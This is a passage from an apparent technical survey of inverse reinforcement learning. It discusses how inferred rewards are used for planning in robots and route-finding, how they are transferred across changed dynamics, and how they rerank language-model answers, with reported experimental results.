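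*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly on a small real car. The researchers recorded one drive and trained GAIL on it in simulation. They then controlled the car either with GAIL's policy or with a planner that used GAIL's reward and value function. Over the best five laps, the car's average distance from the expert's path was 0.56 metres with the policy and 0.37 with the planner. The greatest distance hardly changed. The car was also slower with the planner, at 0.30 metres per second compared with 0.37 for the policy and 1.0 for the expert.

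Han and colleagues concluded that the reward was still informative but the policy had failed to exploit it. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' diagnosis and extends it to a physical robot. However, GAIL had not converged reliably even in simulation, and the planner needed tuning by hand. The experiment is therefore better evidence that planning with the reward can partly compensate for a failed policy than that it can improve a good one.

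IMPLANT added a planner only after training and relied on a simulator someone else had built. More recent systems, including SAILOR (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025, *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*) and MPAIL2, learn the dynamics as well as the reward and plan during training. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues trained MPAIL2 on real robot arms (2026, *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*).

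## What changes when the reward is trained to be used in deployment?

IMPLANT, Qi and colleagues' planner, used a reward that GAIL had learned for training a policy. GAIL's training does not prepare that reward for the states a planner simulates. In some fields, however, engineers intend from the start to use the learned reward in a planner.

### Road maps and off-road vehicles

The largest example is route-finding. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg et al., 2023) inferred a reward from about 110 million recorded trips. The states are road segments and the actions are turns. The reward for each turn depends on features such as travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. When someone asks for directions, a search algorithm finds the path with the highest total reward.

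The engineers keep the reward mainly for computational reasons. The correct turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination, so a policy needs the destination as an extra input. If the policy were a table, this would multiply its size by the number of states, about 200 million on this map. The reward of a road segment does not depend on the destination, so the engineers can score every segment once, store the scores in a database and run a fast graph search for each request. A policy would have to run again at every step of every route. An ideal policy would still recommend the same routes, since the path with the highest reward is also the most probable one in the maximum-entropy model.

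Barnes and colleagues compared the inferred reward with predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The inferred reward raised the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the driver's from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for mopeds and scooters in nine test regions. Both systems plan with a reward, so these gains come from inferring the reward instead of writing it by hand.

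The largest model has 360 million parameters, including a separate one for each road segment, which lets it correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the resulting penalty sent drivers on a long detour. The model learned a bonus for that segment, which offset the penalty. These parameters can also fit bad data, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some learned rewards will reflect noisy or poor routes instead of what drivers want.

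Robot builders also deploy inferred rewards, usually as costs. In off-road driving, for example, engineers infer a map that assigns a cost to each nearby patch of ground, then pass it to a *model predictive controller*, which replans before every action, as IMPLANT does. Han and colleagues call this the dominant approach to planning from demonstrations in continuous control. Users value it because they can add safety constraints and see which plans the robot is considering. But the reward is usually learned with one policy or planner and deployed with another, and someone may have to tune the combination by hand.

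### Searching for corrections

SAILOR, the system that Jain and colleagues built for robot arms, trains its reward alongside the planner that will use it. It has four learned parts:

- The base policy proposes the next eight actions. The researchers train it by behavioural cloning.
- The world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how that state changes after each action.
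- The reward model scores how much a latent state resembles the expert's.
- The critic estimates the value of the state where a simulated plan ends.

At each step, SAILOR looks for the best correction to add to the base policy's plan. It scores each corrected plan as IMPLANT does, from the predicted rewards along the way and the critic's value for the final state. It samples 256 random corrections, simulates each in the world model and uses the best ones to decide where to sample next. After six rounds it carries out the first corrected action, then starts again from the new camera image.

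The training is different from IMPLANT's. If $R(z)$ is the score of a latent state $z$, the reward model's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[R(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R(z)]$$

so training lowers the scores of the learner's states and raises the expert's. An additional penalty keeps the score from changing too steeply between the two. After a warm-up period, the learner's states come from the whole system, planner included. If the planner finds a plan that the reward overrates and the robot carries it out, the resulting states enter the training data and the next update can lower their score. IMPLANT's reward stayed fixed once planning began.

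Jain and colleagues spend about the first 20% of the practice budget running the base policy alone, so that the other parts learn what its mistakes look like. The full system then alternates between practising and updating its models. Every ten rounds, they take 64 recent attempts, run the planner from each recorded state and fine-tune the base policy on the planner's output. This is DAgger with a search algorithm replacing the expert, so it needs no extra human labels. They call this step *expert iteration*. It is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce the output of a slower system.

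SAILOR succeeded more often than a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations in all 12 simulated tasks tested, such as opening a door, stacking blocks and fitting a tool into a slot. This was true for each of the three amounts of demonstration data tried, and the difference was especially large when there were few demonstrations.

On three of the tasks, the researchers trained cloned policies on up to 200 demonstrations, roughly five to ten times as many as SAILOR had. The policies stopped improving after about 100 demonstrations and never caught up with SAILOR. However, SAILOR also practiced for between 100,000 and 500,000 steps in the simulator, while the cloned policies had no practice. The experiment therefore shows that practice can replace many demonstrations, which is useful where practice is easy to get.

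A second baseline, which did practise, learned a reward with the same loss and used it to train the cloned policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a world model. It didn't match SAILOR, even with five times as much interaction.

The learned reward also seems to detect specific mistakes. The researchers let the base policy fail at a task, moved the robot back to a point where it could still succeed, and let SAILOR continue from there. The reward scored the two attempts differently from around the point where the base policy went wrong, for example when it gripped a tool correctly but narrowly missed the hook.

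A stronger search could exploit errors in the reward, so Jain and colleagues increased the number of sampled plans. Performance improved up to 256 samples, the number used in training, and didn't fall with eight times as many. The system has some protection against such errors because it searches only for corrections to a reasonable plan and lowers a plan's score when its five critics disagree. The test varied only the number of samples, so it doesn't show what would happen if the planner could move further from the base policy.

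### A planner in place of the policy

Han and colleagues' method, MPAIL, replaces the policy with a planner that computes its actions anew at every step. The planner acts during practice, and each round updates the discriminator and a value function.

It samples 512 action sequences, simulates them and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. If plan $i$ has score $G_i$, its weight is

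$$w_i = \frac{e^{G_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{G_j/\lambda}}$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on the best plans. In the earlier delivery example, steering left scored 5.56 and carrying on scored 3.69. With $\lambda = 1$, their weights are 0.87 and 0.13. If steering left means turning the wheels by 20 degrees, the average is about 17 degrees. The planner then resamples around this average and repeats.

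Han and colleagues first tested MPAIL on a simulated car that had to drive to a point 10 metres east and 10 metres north and then circle near it. They trained it on four demonstrations, with every trip starting within about a metre of the same place, then tested it with cars scattered over a square 40 metres wide and facing in random directions. Many more cars reached the goal with MPAIL's planner than with GAIL's policy. Some of GAIL's cars hardly moved when they started close to the demonstrated route but facing the wrong way. The planner could simulate at most 3 metres of driving, and some trips were up to 15 times that long, so the learned reward and value function must have given useful guidance well outside the demonstrations.

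MPAIL had an advantage in that test because its planner used a simple model of how cars steer. The researchers therefore trained a version that had to learn the dynamics from its own practice, which gave it the same information as GAIL. This version still brought more cars to the goal than GAIL did, so the supplied model doesn't explain all of the improvement. However, cars that started far away took longer routes than they did with the supplied model.

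The earlier trial on a small real car also included MPAIL. The single recording lasted 12 seconds and contained positions and speeds but no steering commands. The table compares MPAIL's results with those of GAIL's policy and the planner that used GAIL's reward.

| Method | Average distance from the expert's path | Greatest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
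| Planner using GAIL's reward | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |
| Expert | – | – | 1.0 m/s |

Training with a planner more than halved the average error and more than doubled the speed, compared with adding a planner after training. Han and colleagues conclude that the discriminator learned a more useful reward because the planner was a better opponent for it than GAIL's policy. The two methods also calculated the reward from the discriminator's output in different ways, which could account for part of the difference. The results cover only one track.

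### Keeping the reward informative

MPAIL does not escape the problem that makes GAIL's discriminator useless after perfect training. Its ideal reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r(s,s') = \log\frac{\rho_E(s,s')}{\rho_\pi(s,s')}$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the learner make that step. If the learner matches the expert, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero everywhere. On the real car, the costs ranged only from −0.022 to −0.018, compared with −3 to 3 in simulated benchmarks. A planner needs only differences between plans, so even this almost flat reward was enough to steer by.

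MPAIL2, the successor that Han and colleagues trained on real robot arms, learns its reward by comparing the expert with everything the learner has done. Early failures stay in the comparison, so the reward still has examples to penalise after the robot has improved. The reward is also trained on many more states, which matters because a planner uses it to score hundreds of imagined futures at every step. When the researchers used only recent data to train the reward, value function and policy, success in simulated pick-and-place fell from a best of 58% to zero. They changed the data for all three together, so the reward's share of that drop is unknown.

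It also matters whether the reward scores actions or outcomes. In a simulated block-pushing task, the researchers compared a reward based on each state and action with one based on each state and the next state. Both ranked the robot's attempts usefully at first. Late in training, the action-based reward ranked them no better than chance, while the outcome-based reward still had a correlation of 0.27 with the true return. By then the robot was moving much like the expert, whether or not the block went where it should. The outcome-based reward would be the better one to save, although it didn't produce more successes on this task.

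The reward must also be kept from distorting the world model. When Han and colleagues let the reward and value losses shape the latent state, the demonstrations' latent states shrank to almost a single point for part of training in four of five runs, and the reward could no longer distinguish expert behaviour from the robot's. MPAIL2 trains its latent state only to predict what happens next, and SAILOR also keeps the reward's loss out of its world model.

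### How much is due to the reward?

Unlike a cloned policy, SAILOR gets practice and has a world model, a reward and a planner. The reinforcement learning baseline also gets practice and uses the same type of reward, but it lacks the world model and planner. Removing any one of the warm-up period, the expert data used to train the world model, or distillation lowers performance, but none of these tests shows how much of SAILOR's performance comes from using the reward in deployment.

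Han and colleagues made a fair comparison with MPAIL2 by giving a policy the same world model during training and then letting it act without a planner. The table gives success rates on real robot arms for the best saved version of each system, with the final version's rate in brackets.

| System | Pushing a block | Pick-and-place | Putting a mug on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 100% (62%) | 82% (68%) | 55% (35%) |
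| Without the planner | 64% (34%) | 16% (16%) | 4% (2%) |
| Without the planner or world model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning | 94% | 12% | 34% |

In block-pushing, most of the gain came from the world model, which raised success from zero to 64% before the planner was added. In the other two tasks, most of the gain appeared only with the planner. The robot learned pick-and-place from ten demonstrations and less than 40 minutes of training. When it missed a grasp, it often went back and tried again, whereas the cloned policy tended to continue to the target as if it were holding the block.

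These figures come from three training runs per task, and the researchers picked the best version after testing several. Performance on block-pushing dropped a lot by the end of training, so an engineer would need a way to decide when to stop.

Removing the planner from MPAIL2 also changed how the robot practised, so the gap in the table could come from better training data as well as better decisions in deployment. The researchers separated these effects in simulated block-pushing by running the same saved systems with the planner on and off. At iteration 200, the planner succeeded 70% of the time and the policy 36%, but by iteration 500 the planner had fallen to 34% and the policy had risen to 63%. Results varied widely between runs, though the policy did better in four of the five by the end.

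The reward still agreed with the true return as well as before, so Han and colleagues think the planner lost its advantage because of its search. Its averaged plan had drifted away from the best plan it had sampled. A better search method might therefore have preserved the advantage. But in this task, planning with the reward helped most while the reward was still changing and the policy had not yet adapted to it.

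Another way to measure the reward's contribution is to remove it from the planner's score while keeping the planner and its dynamics model. In MPAIL's simulated driving task, a planner that used only the value function improved quickly but was unstable. One that used only the reward worked better with longer plans, but cars that started facing away from the goal often drove around at random. The planner needed the reward to stay close to the expert's behaviour and the value function to return to that behaviour when it was far from it.

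On the real car, by contrast, the planner with GAIL's reward did best when it ignored GAIL's value function. The versions that used the value function often drove in circles. It had learned to predict returns under GAIL's policy, which also tended to drive in circles. A value function saved along with the reward therefore won't necessarily help the planner.

### Deploying only a distilled policy

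Someone could accept most of these results and still discard the reward, using the planner to generate good behaviour during training and deploying only a policy that learns from it. MPAIL2's results support this approach, because a policy trained on the planner's data eventually outperformed the planner. SAILOR's ablation shows that distillation improves the complete system, but it doesn't measure how well the distilled policy would do alone.

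A weakness of distillation is that the policy learns only from situations in which the planner has already run. Jain and colleagues distil the search into the policy to avoid repeating it in similar situations, and keep the planner for the rest. Han and colleagues' 40-metre test suggests that planning is most useful in unfamiliar places. But the GAIL policy in that test was not trained on a planner's output, so we don't know how a distilled policy would have performed there.

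A distilled policy takes less computation to run. SAILOR simulates 12,288 steps for every action it takes, in six rounds of 256 plans, each eight steps long. Training it took 36 hours on one graphics processor for the longest tasks, but Jain and colleagues do not report how long it takes to choose an action in deployment. MPAIL2 simulates 17,920 steps per action and chose about ten actions a second on a real robot arm. That is fast enough for moving blocks, but could be too slow for a task that needs quicker reactions.

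MPAIL planned 20 times a second on the small car, using a much simpler model of the dynamics. In simulation, it took about 10% less time to run than GAIL's policy with two refinements per plan, and about 10% more with five. Sampling plans becomes harder as robots get more joints. For a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors, a ten-step plan contains 80 numbers, and MPAIL was slow to learn to walk. MPAIL2 takes 5% of its candidate plans from a policy, so a policy may be worth keeping even in a system that acts through a planner.

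Planning further ahead is also less reliable. In recordings of the real block-pushing task held out from training, MPAIL2's error in predicting the reward was 7% of the reward's normal variation one step ahead and 43% seven steps ahead. Extra computing power would let the planner compare more plans, but it wouldn't make these predictions more accurate.

The delay can be much shorter when a planner scores whole paths directly. *TOAD* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) searches for car trajectories that score highly under an existing driving system's scoring model, and the search adds 1.9 milliseconds. Because the scoring model was already part of the system, this shows how fast a search can be, but not how well an inferred reward would guide it.

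A robot can also save computation by using the policy in ordinary situations and planning only when something goes wrong. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* (2026) applies this idea to simulated driving. A cloned policy normally drives the car, and when the policy begins to fail, a planner uses a learned world model and reward to look for a way to recover. On the nuPlan and CARLA benchmarks, the planner consistently recovered from unfamiliar situations in which the policy failed.

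## Can the inferred reward train a policy for a changed environment?

A planner that helps a car recover from an unfamiliar situation still assumes that the car responds to its controls as it did in training. Even MPAIL's cars, which started in new places, drove under the old dynamics. When the dynamics change, engineers may need a new policy, and Ng and Russell recommended using the inferred reward in this situation.

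### Swapping the two actions

In the left/right environment, "left" led to A and "right" led to B. Suppose someone swaps the controls so that "left" leads to B and "right" to A. Leaving A is still worth 1 to the expert, so the best action is now "right". The table gives the total reward for each trip under three reward functions that all produced the same behaviour before the swap.

| Reward | "Left", now to B | "Right", now to A | Better action |
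|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | "Right" |
| Shaped reward | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 − 3 = −3 | "Left" |
| Log-probabilities of the old policy | −0.31 + 0 = −0.31 | −1.31 + 0 = −1.31 | "Left" |

The shaped reward fails because it gives "left" 4 points for leading to A, and "left" no longer leads there. As Fu and colleagues point out, shaping is harmless only while each action leads to the state whose potential was used to compute its score. The log-probabilities fail for the same reason, since they include the value of everything that used to follow each action. An engineer who retrained on either reward would get a policy that still prefers "left", so retraining would be no better than keeping the old policy.

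A reward that depends only on states would transfer. Suppose the engineer assumes that the expert has such a reward. The old policy went left 73.1% of the time, so the log-probabilities of the two actions differ by 1. Both trips begin in the same state, so A's reward must be 1 higher than B's. Under the new dynamics, going right earns more reward. The engineer has recovered this reward without having stored it, using the old policy, the old dynamics, the expert's temperature and the assumption that reward depends only on states.

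The assumption matters because an expert who liked pressing the left button would have produced the same log, and would keep pressing it after the swap. The data can sometimes refute the assumption. Cao and colleagues give a test for whether any state-only reward could explain a given policy. For example, if two buttons both led to A and the expert pressed one more often, no state-only reward would explain the preference.

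### Separating the reward from the dynamics

AIRL is designed to find a state-only reward without being given the dynamics. Its discriminator adds an inferred reward, $g$, to a shaping term, $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, and after ideal training the total, $f$, equals the log-probability of the expert's action. If $g$ can depend on the action, $g$ itself can equal that log-probability, and it may then fail to transfer. Fu and colleagues therefore let $g$ depend only on the state. Two actions in the same state can then get different values of $f$ only through $h(s')$, which depends on the next state.

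In the original left/right environment, $f$ must be −0.31 for "left" and −1.31 for "right", so $h$ has to be 1 higher at A than at B. The expert has no choice when leaving A or B, so $f$ is zero there and $g$ must equal $h$. The inferred reward is therefore also 1 higher at A, which is correct.

Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ generally recovers the true reward up to a constant when three conditions hold. The true reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, and any two states are joined by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can be reached in one step from some shared state. They also prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

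They tested the method on two changed environments. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to pass a wall on the left during training, and the researchers then moved the wall so that it had to pass on the right. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives Fu and colleagues' average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

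| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's old policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy, AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| New policy, AIRL reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy, true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the point reached its goal almost as efficiently as with the true reward. The ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, although the original ant had run sideways. GAIL's policy was not trained in the new environments, but that alone does not explain its failure, because the policies trained there on AIRL's state-action reward did about as badly.

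The ant still scored only 41% of what it did when trained on the true reward. The state-only reward was also worse for ordinary imitation. On an unchanged HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 892 with the state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward, compared with the expert's 1,811.

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the restriction of the reward to states. The true reward in walking tasks usually penalizes large motor commands, which a state-only reward cannot do. They found that an ant trained on a state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

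Their method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on the action and restricts the shaping term instead. The potential of a state is its *empowerment*, which is how much the agent's choice of action affects what happens next. They estimate it by training a model to guess the action from the states before and after it. EAIRL also encourages the policy to seek states with high empowerment, which is meant to stop the policy from copying the demonstrations too narrowly.

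In similar tests, EAIRL scored −7.01 in the maze, compared with −8.07 for state-only AIRL and −4.98 for an expert trained on the true reward. On the ant, EAIRL scored 348, state-only AIRL 176 and the expert 433. These are large gains, but they come from two environments with five runs each, and it isn't clear why the method should find the right reward. In Fu and colleagues' analysis, separating out the potential leaves the true reward when that potential is the value function. Unlike a state's value, its empowerment by definition doesn't depend on the expert's goal.

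### Watching the expert in several environments

An engineer who doesn't want to assume that the reward depends only on the state can watch the expert again after the dynamics change. An expert who switches from "left" to "right" after the swap evidently wants A, while one who keeps pressing "left" evidently likes pressing that button.

Let $l$ and $r$ be the rewards for pressing the two buttons, and $a$ and $b$ the rewards for leaving A and B. The expert's behaviour before the swap shows that $(l + a) - (r + b) = 1$. Its behaviour afterwards shows that $(l + b) - (r + a) = -1$. Adding the equations gives $l = r$, and subtracting them gives $a - b = 1$. The shaped reward satisfies only the equation from before the swap.

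Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general test. For each environment, the formula that Cao and colleagues derived gives the reward in terms of the expert's policy and an unknown value function. If two experts share a reward, the two formulas must agree:

$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]$$

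This gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, with two unknown values per state. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank $2|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The rank is the number of linearly independent equations, and a computer can check it from the dynamics before anyone records a demonstration. The two experts can act in the same environment if one discounts the future more heavily than the other and the environment passes a similar test. They can also be the same person at different times, such as a delivery operator before and after a street closes.

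Some rewards can't be identified however many experts an engineer observes. If part of the state changes by itself, as the weather does, no behaviour can show how much the operator enjoys sunshine, because the operator can't affect it. But this ambiguity may be harmless. Rolland and colleagues proved that rewards inferred from two environments are sufficient for a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing new. In a simulated grid with random winds, observing four experts who faced different wind patterns didn't reveal the true reward, but the recovered reward produced the best policy for a new wind pattern.

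The rank test assumes perfect knowledge of each expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, shows that the test can badly mislead an engineer who has only recordings. In the paper's example, an expert prefers one of two states, but its actions have almost no effect on which state it reaches in either training environment. It therefore acts almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign explains its behaviour nearly as well. The two environments still pass the rank test. In a new environment where actions do matter, the reversed reward trains a policy to avoid the state the expert prefers.

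Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment leaves certain changes to the reward undetectable, and these changes form a flat space, like a line or a plane. Two environments narrow the reward down to where their spaces intersect. If two lines cross at a narrow angle, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. Suppose both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward. A policy trained on that reward in *any* dynamics then loses at most

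$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second-smallest angle between the two spaces. (The smallest is always zero, because no environment reveals a constant added to every reward.) Halving a small angle makes the bound four times as large. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the expert's randomness and the size of the problem. For the usual entropy bonus, with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than the temperature, they contribute a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The theorem is therefore useful for choosing environments but not for calculating how much data to collect.

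They tested the prediction in another windy grid, inferring a reward from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. When stronger winds made the experts' environments more different, the inferred reward transferred better, both to a south wind and to a grid with no wind in which each action did what another used to do.

With only one expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers dynamics close to the originals. They limit the size of the reward and attach it to actions instead of outcomes, so a small change in dynamics can do only limited damage. More recordings from the same environment don't remove that damage. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that even a small change can defeat transfer, but its proof allows rewards of any size that depend on an action's outcome. For the robot whose brakes work half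 the time on ice, rewards of +5 for stopping and −5 for sliding average zero. If new tyres raise the chance of stopping to 60%, the average becomes 1. With rewards of +500 and −500, it becomes 100.

### Using data from the new environment

Engineers usually infer a reward in the old environment and then treat it as fixed while training in the new one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, May 2026) showed that solving both problems together can be more accurate. The paper calls the environment with the demonstrations the *source* and the new one the *target*. The method needs only recorded transitions from the target, which can come from any sufficiently varied behaviour and need no reward labels.

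The method selects one reward from the feasible set by fixing the average reward of an *anchor* in every state. In a medical task, the anchor might be giving no treatment, if the reward for that is known. The reward of every other action then follows from the expert's action probabilities and the source dynamics.

The transfer serves the expert's goal only if the anchor is correct. In the left/right environment, an engineer might fix the rewards for "right", for leaving A and for leaving B at zero. The reward for "left" must then be 1 to explain the expert's behaviour, and a policy trained on this reward after the swap chooses the wrong action. Hao and colleagues' guarantees cover how accurately their method estimates the anchored reward's consequences, not whether the anchor was correct.

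Their improvement concerns errors left over from fitting the source. Suppose an estimate $q_1$, from which they calculate the reward, is wrong by $\delta$. The equation it should satisfy in the source then fails by

$$b_1 = -(I - \gamma_1 P_1)\,\delta$$

where $P_1$ averages over next states, with the anchor choosing the next action. The usual two-stage method passes $\delta$ on to the target's reward. But the size of the failure reveals the error, because $(I - \gamma_1 P_1)^{-1} b_1 = -\delta$. Solving the source and target equations jointly applies this correction automatically. The correction is imperfect with real data, since engineers must estimate $P_1$ too. A two-stage method that solved its source equation exactly would also have no such error to pass on.

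Hao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error in the target's Q-function shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data from each environment. The resulting bound on lost return shrinks more slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as much data. The proof requires an expert who is optimal apart from a known kind of randomness, and source data that cover the situations a good target policy would meet. The guarantee therefore would not apply to a robot whose new job takes it along kerbs the operator always avoided.

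The test of the method used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in how patients responded, and the data comprised 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. With the least random target policy, joint estimation cut the average squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss in return fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, or less than 2%. Better value estimates improve treatment only when they change which treatment ranks highest, and here they seldom did. Every method compared transferred a reward, so the test doesn't show how the unchanged source policy would have performed.

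A stored source policy could not have adjusted to the new patients by itself, but the method does not use a stored reward. It starts from the expert's action probabilities and the source transitions, and its reward estimate also depends on the target environment. An engineer who expects to use the method should keep the policy and the source data.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Recording an expert is often expensive, while changing a simulator's friction or moving a few walls is cheap. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which dynamics an expert should demonstrate in. Their algorithm has two phases:

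1. Go through the available dynamics in turn, recording the expert in each, until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. Repeatedly record the expert in the dynamics that would add the most information compared with what the earlier recordings already provide, and update the estimate.

How much a recording reveals about some aspect of the reward depends on how strongly the expert's behaviour would change if that aspect changed. In the left/right environment, after a hundred recordings made before the swap, another from before the swap would add little. These recordings don't show whether the expert likes A or the left button, so the algorithm would select a recording made after the swap.

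Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's temperature is known. The algorithm also has to compute the best policy in each of the available dynamics. After $N$ recorded trips, the loss from using the inferred reward in dynamics $P$ is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{N} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the available dynamics can reveal, $d_\star$ also reflects the noise in the expert's behaviour, and $B$ limits the size of the weights. The first term doesn't grow with the number of available dynamics, although having more of them makes the first phase longer. The second term measures how strongly good behaviour under $P$ depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal. It is zero for the dynamics the algorithm could choose from,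 and for other dynamics, more recordings cannot reduce it.

In one experiment, the algorithm could choose among 100 small mazes with the same three goals. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 recordings as a method that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The proof doesn't cover this version, but the full algorithm matched it after about 60 recordings. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random through such a maze shows that all the reachable places are equally attractive.

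The researchers also generated random 20-state environments and inferred rewards from 100 recordings in up to ten dynamics. They then tested each method on 1,000 new dynamics. The table shows the worst loss in return, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of training dynamics differed substantially, while in the "mixed" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
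|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward from all dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, one robust policy from several dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the cloned policy outperformed a policy retrained on the inferred reward, and retraining on GAIL's reward did even worse. When the dynamics differed evenly, most of the improvement came from seeing the expert in several environments, and RIME got much of it with a single policy and no retraining. The inferred reward helped most in the mixed sets, but only when the algorithm also chose where to record the expert. When the dynamics were taken in turn instead, a policy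 trained on the resulting reward barely outperformed the clone.

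## What can a kept reward do for language models trained on demonstrations?

When a language model writes an answer, the dynamics never change: each action adds one token to the text so far. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, point out that these known, deterministic dynamics set language models apart from the usual subjects of imitation learning. Qi and colleagues' planner needed a physics simulator to predict where a robot's actions would lead. An engineer with a language model can simply let it write several answers and see how each one turns out. (A conversation is less predictable, because it also depends on what the user types next.)

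*Best-of-N selection* therefore takes the place of planning. The system samples $N$ complete answers to a prompt $x$ and returns the one with the highest reward:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} r(x, y)$$

The engineer scores each candidate after it is complete, so no value function is needed to estimate what comes later. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, 16 independent attempts include at least one correct solution 81% of the time. How much of this possible gain the engineer gets depends on how well the reward identifies a correct solution.

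### Learning a reward from worked solutions

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a reward on worked solutions and tested three uses for it. Their method, R-AIRL, adapts adversarial imitation to step-by-step reasoning and uses a critic as the discriminator.

When training the critic, Fanconi and colleagues labelled a policy's solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's. The bad examples were policy solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The more obvious method, labelling every expert solution as good and every policy solution as bad, would let the critic succeed just by recognising the expert's writing style.

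With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school arithmetic was 31% when the critic only separated the expert's solutions from the policy's, and 56% when the critic used matching answers. The inserted errors hardly changed this accuracy, but they made the critic better at ranking solutions.

Fanconi and colleagues say the method needs no external verifier, since the answers come from the demonstrations. But on problems with one correct answer, comparing final answers works much like a verifier. The method would be hard to apply to essays, because two good essays rarely match.

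The critic estimates the probability $D$ that a token belongs to a good solution, and the token's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, as in AIRL. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.2, and 0.5 gives zero. The researchers tried three versions of this reward: *sparse*, which scores only the last token, *interval*, which scores every fifteenth token, and *dense*, which scores every token. For each question, the policy writes eight solutions, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

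The table shows accuracy with the sparse reward on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (academic questions) and MedReason (medical exam questions). Each cell gives three figures in order: accuracy after supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, after R-AIRL training, and after R-AIRL training with the reward used to pick the best of 16 solutions.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
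| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 85.8 → 88.8 | 48.1 → 48.5 → 51.5 | 65.4 → 67.1 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 → 80.6 → 82.1 | 47.2 → 43.3 → 42.3 | 79.5 → 77.6 → 79.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 → 90.4 → 93.0 | 53.9 → 55.6 → 62.1 | 67.4 → 68.9 → 69.9 |

R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. The gains on GSM8K are large, but the others are under two points, which is within the margin of error. Training with a program that checks the final answer beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations, by about one to five points, so it is the better choice when such a program is available.

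### Picking the best of 16 solutions

Reranking tests whether the reward can still improve the results of a policy already trained on it. Across three models, three subjects and three versions of the reward, choosing the solution with the highest reward out of 16 beat choosing one at random in 26 of 27 settings.

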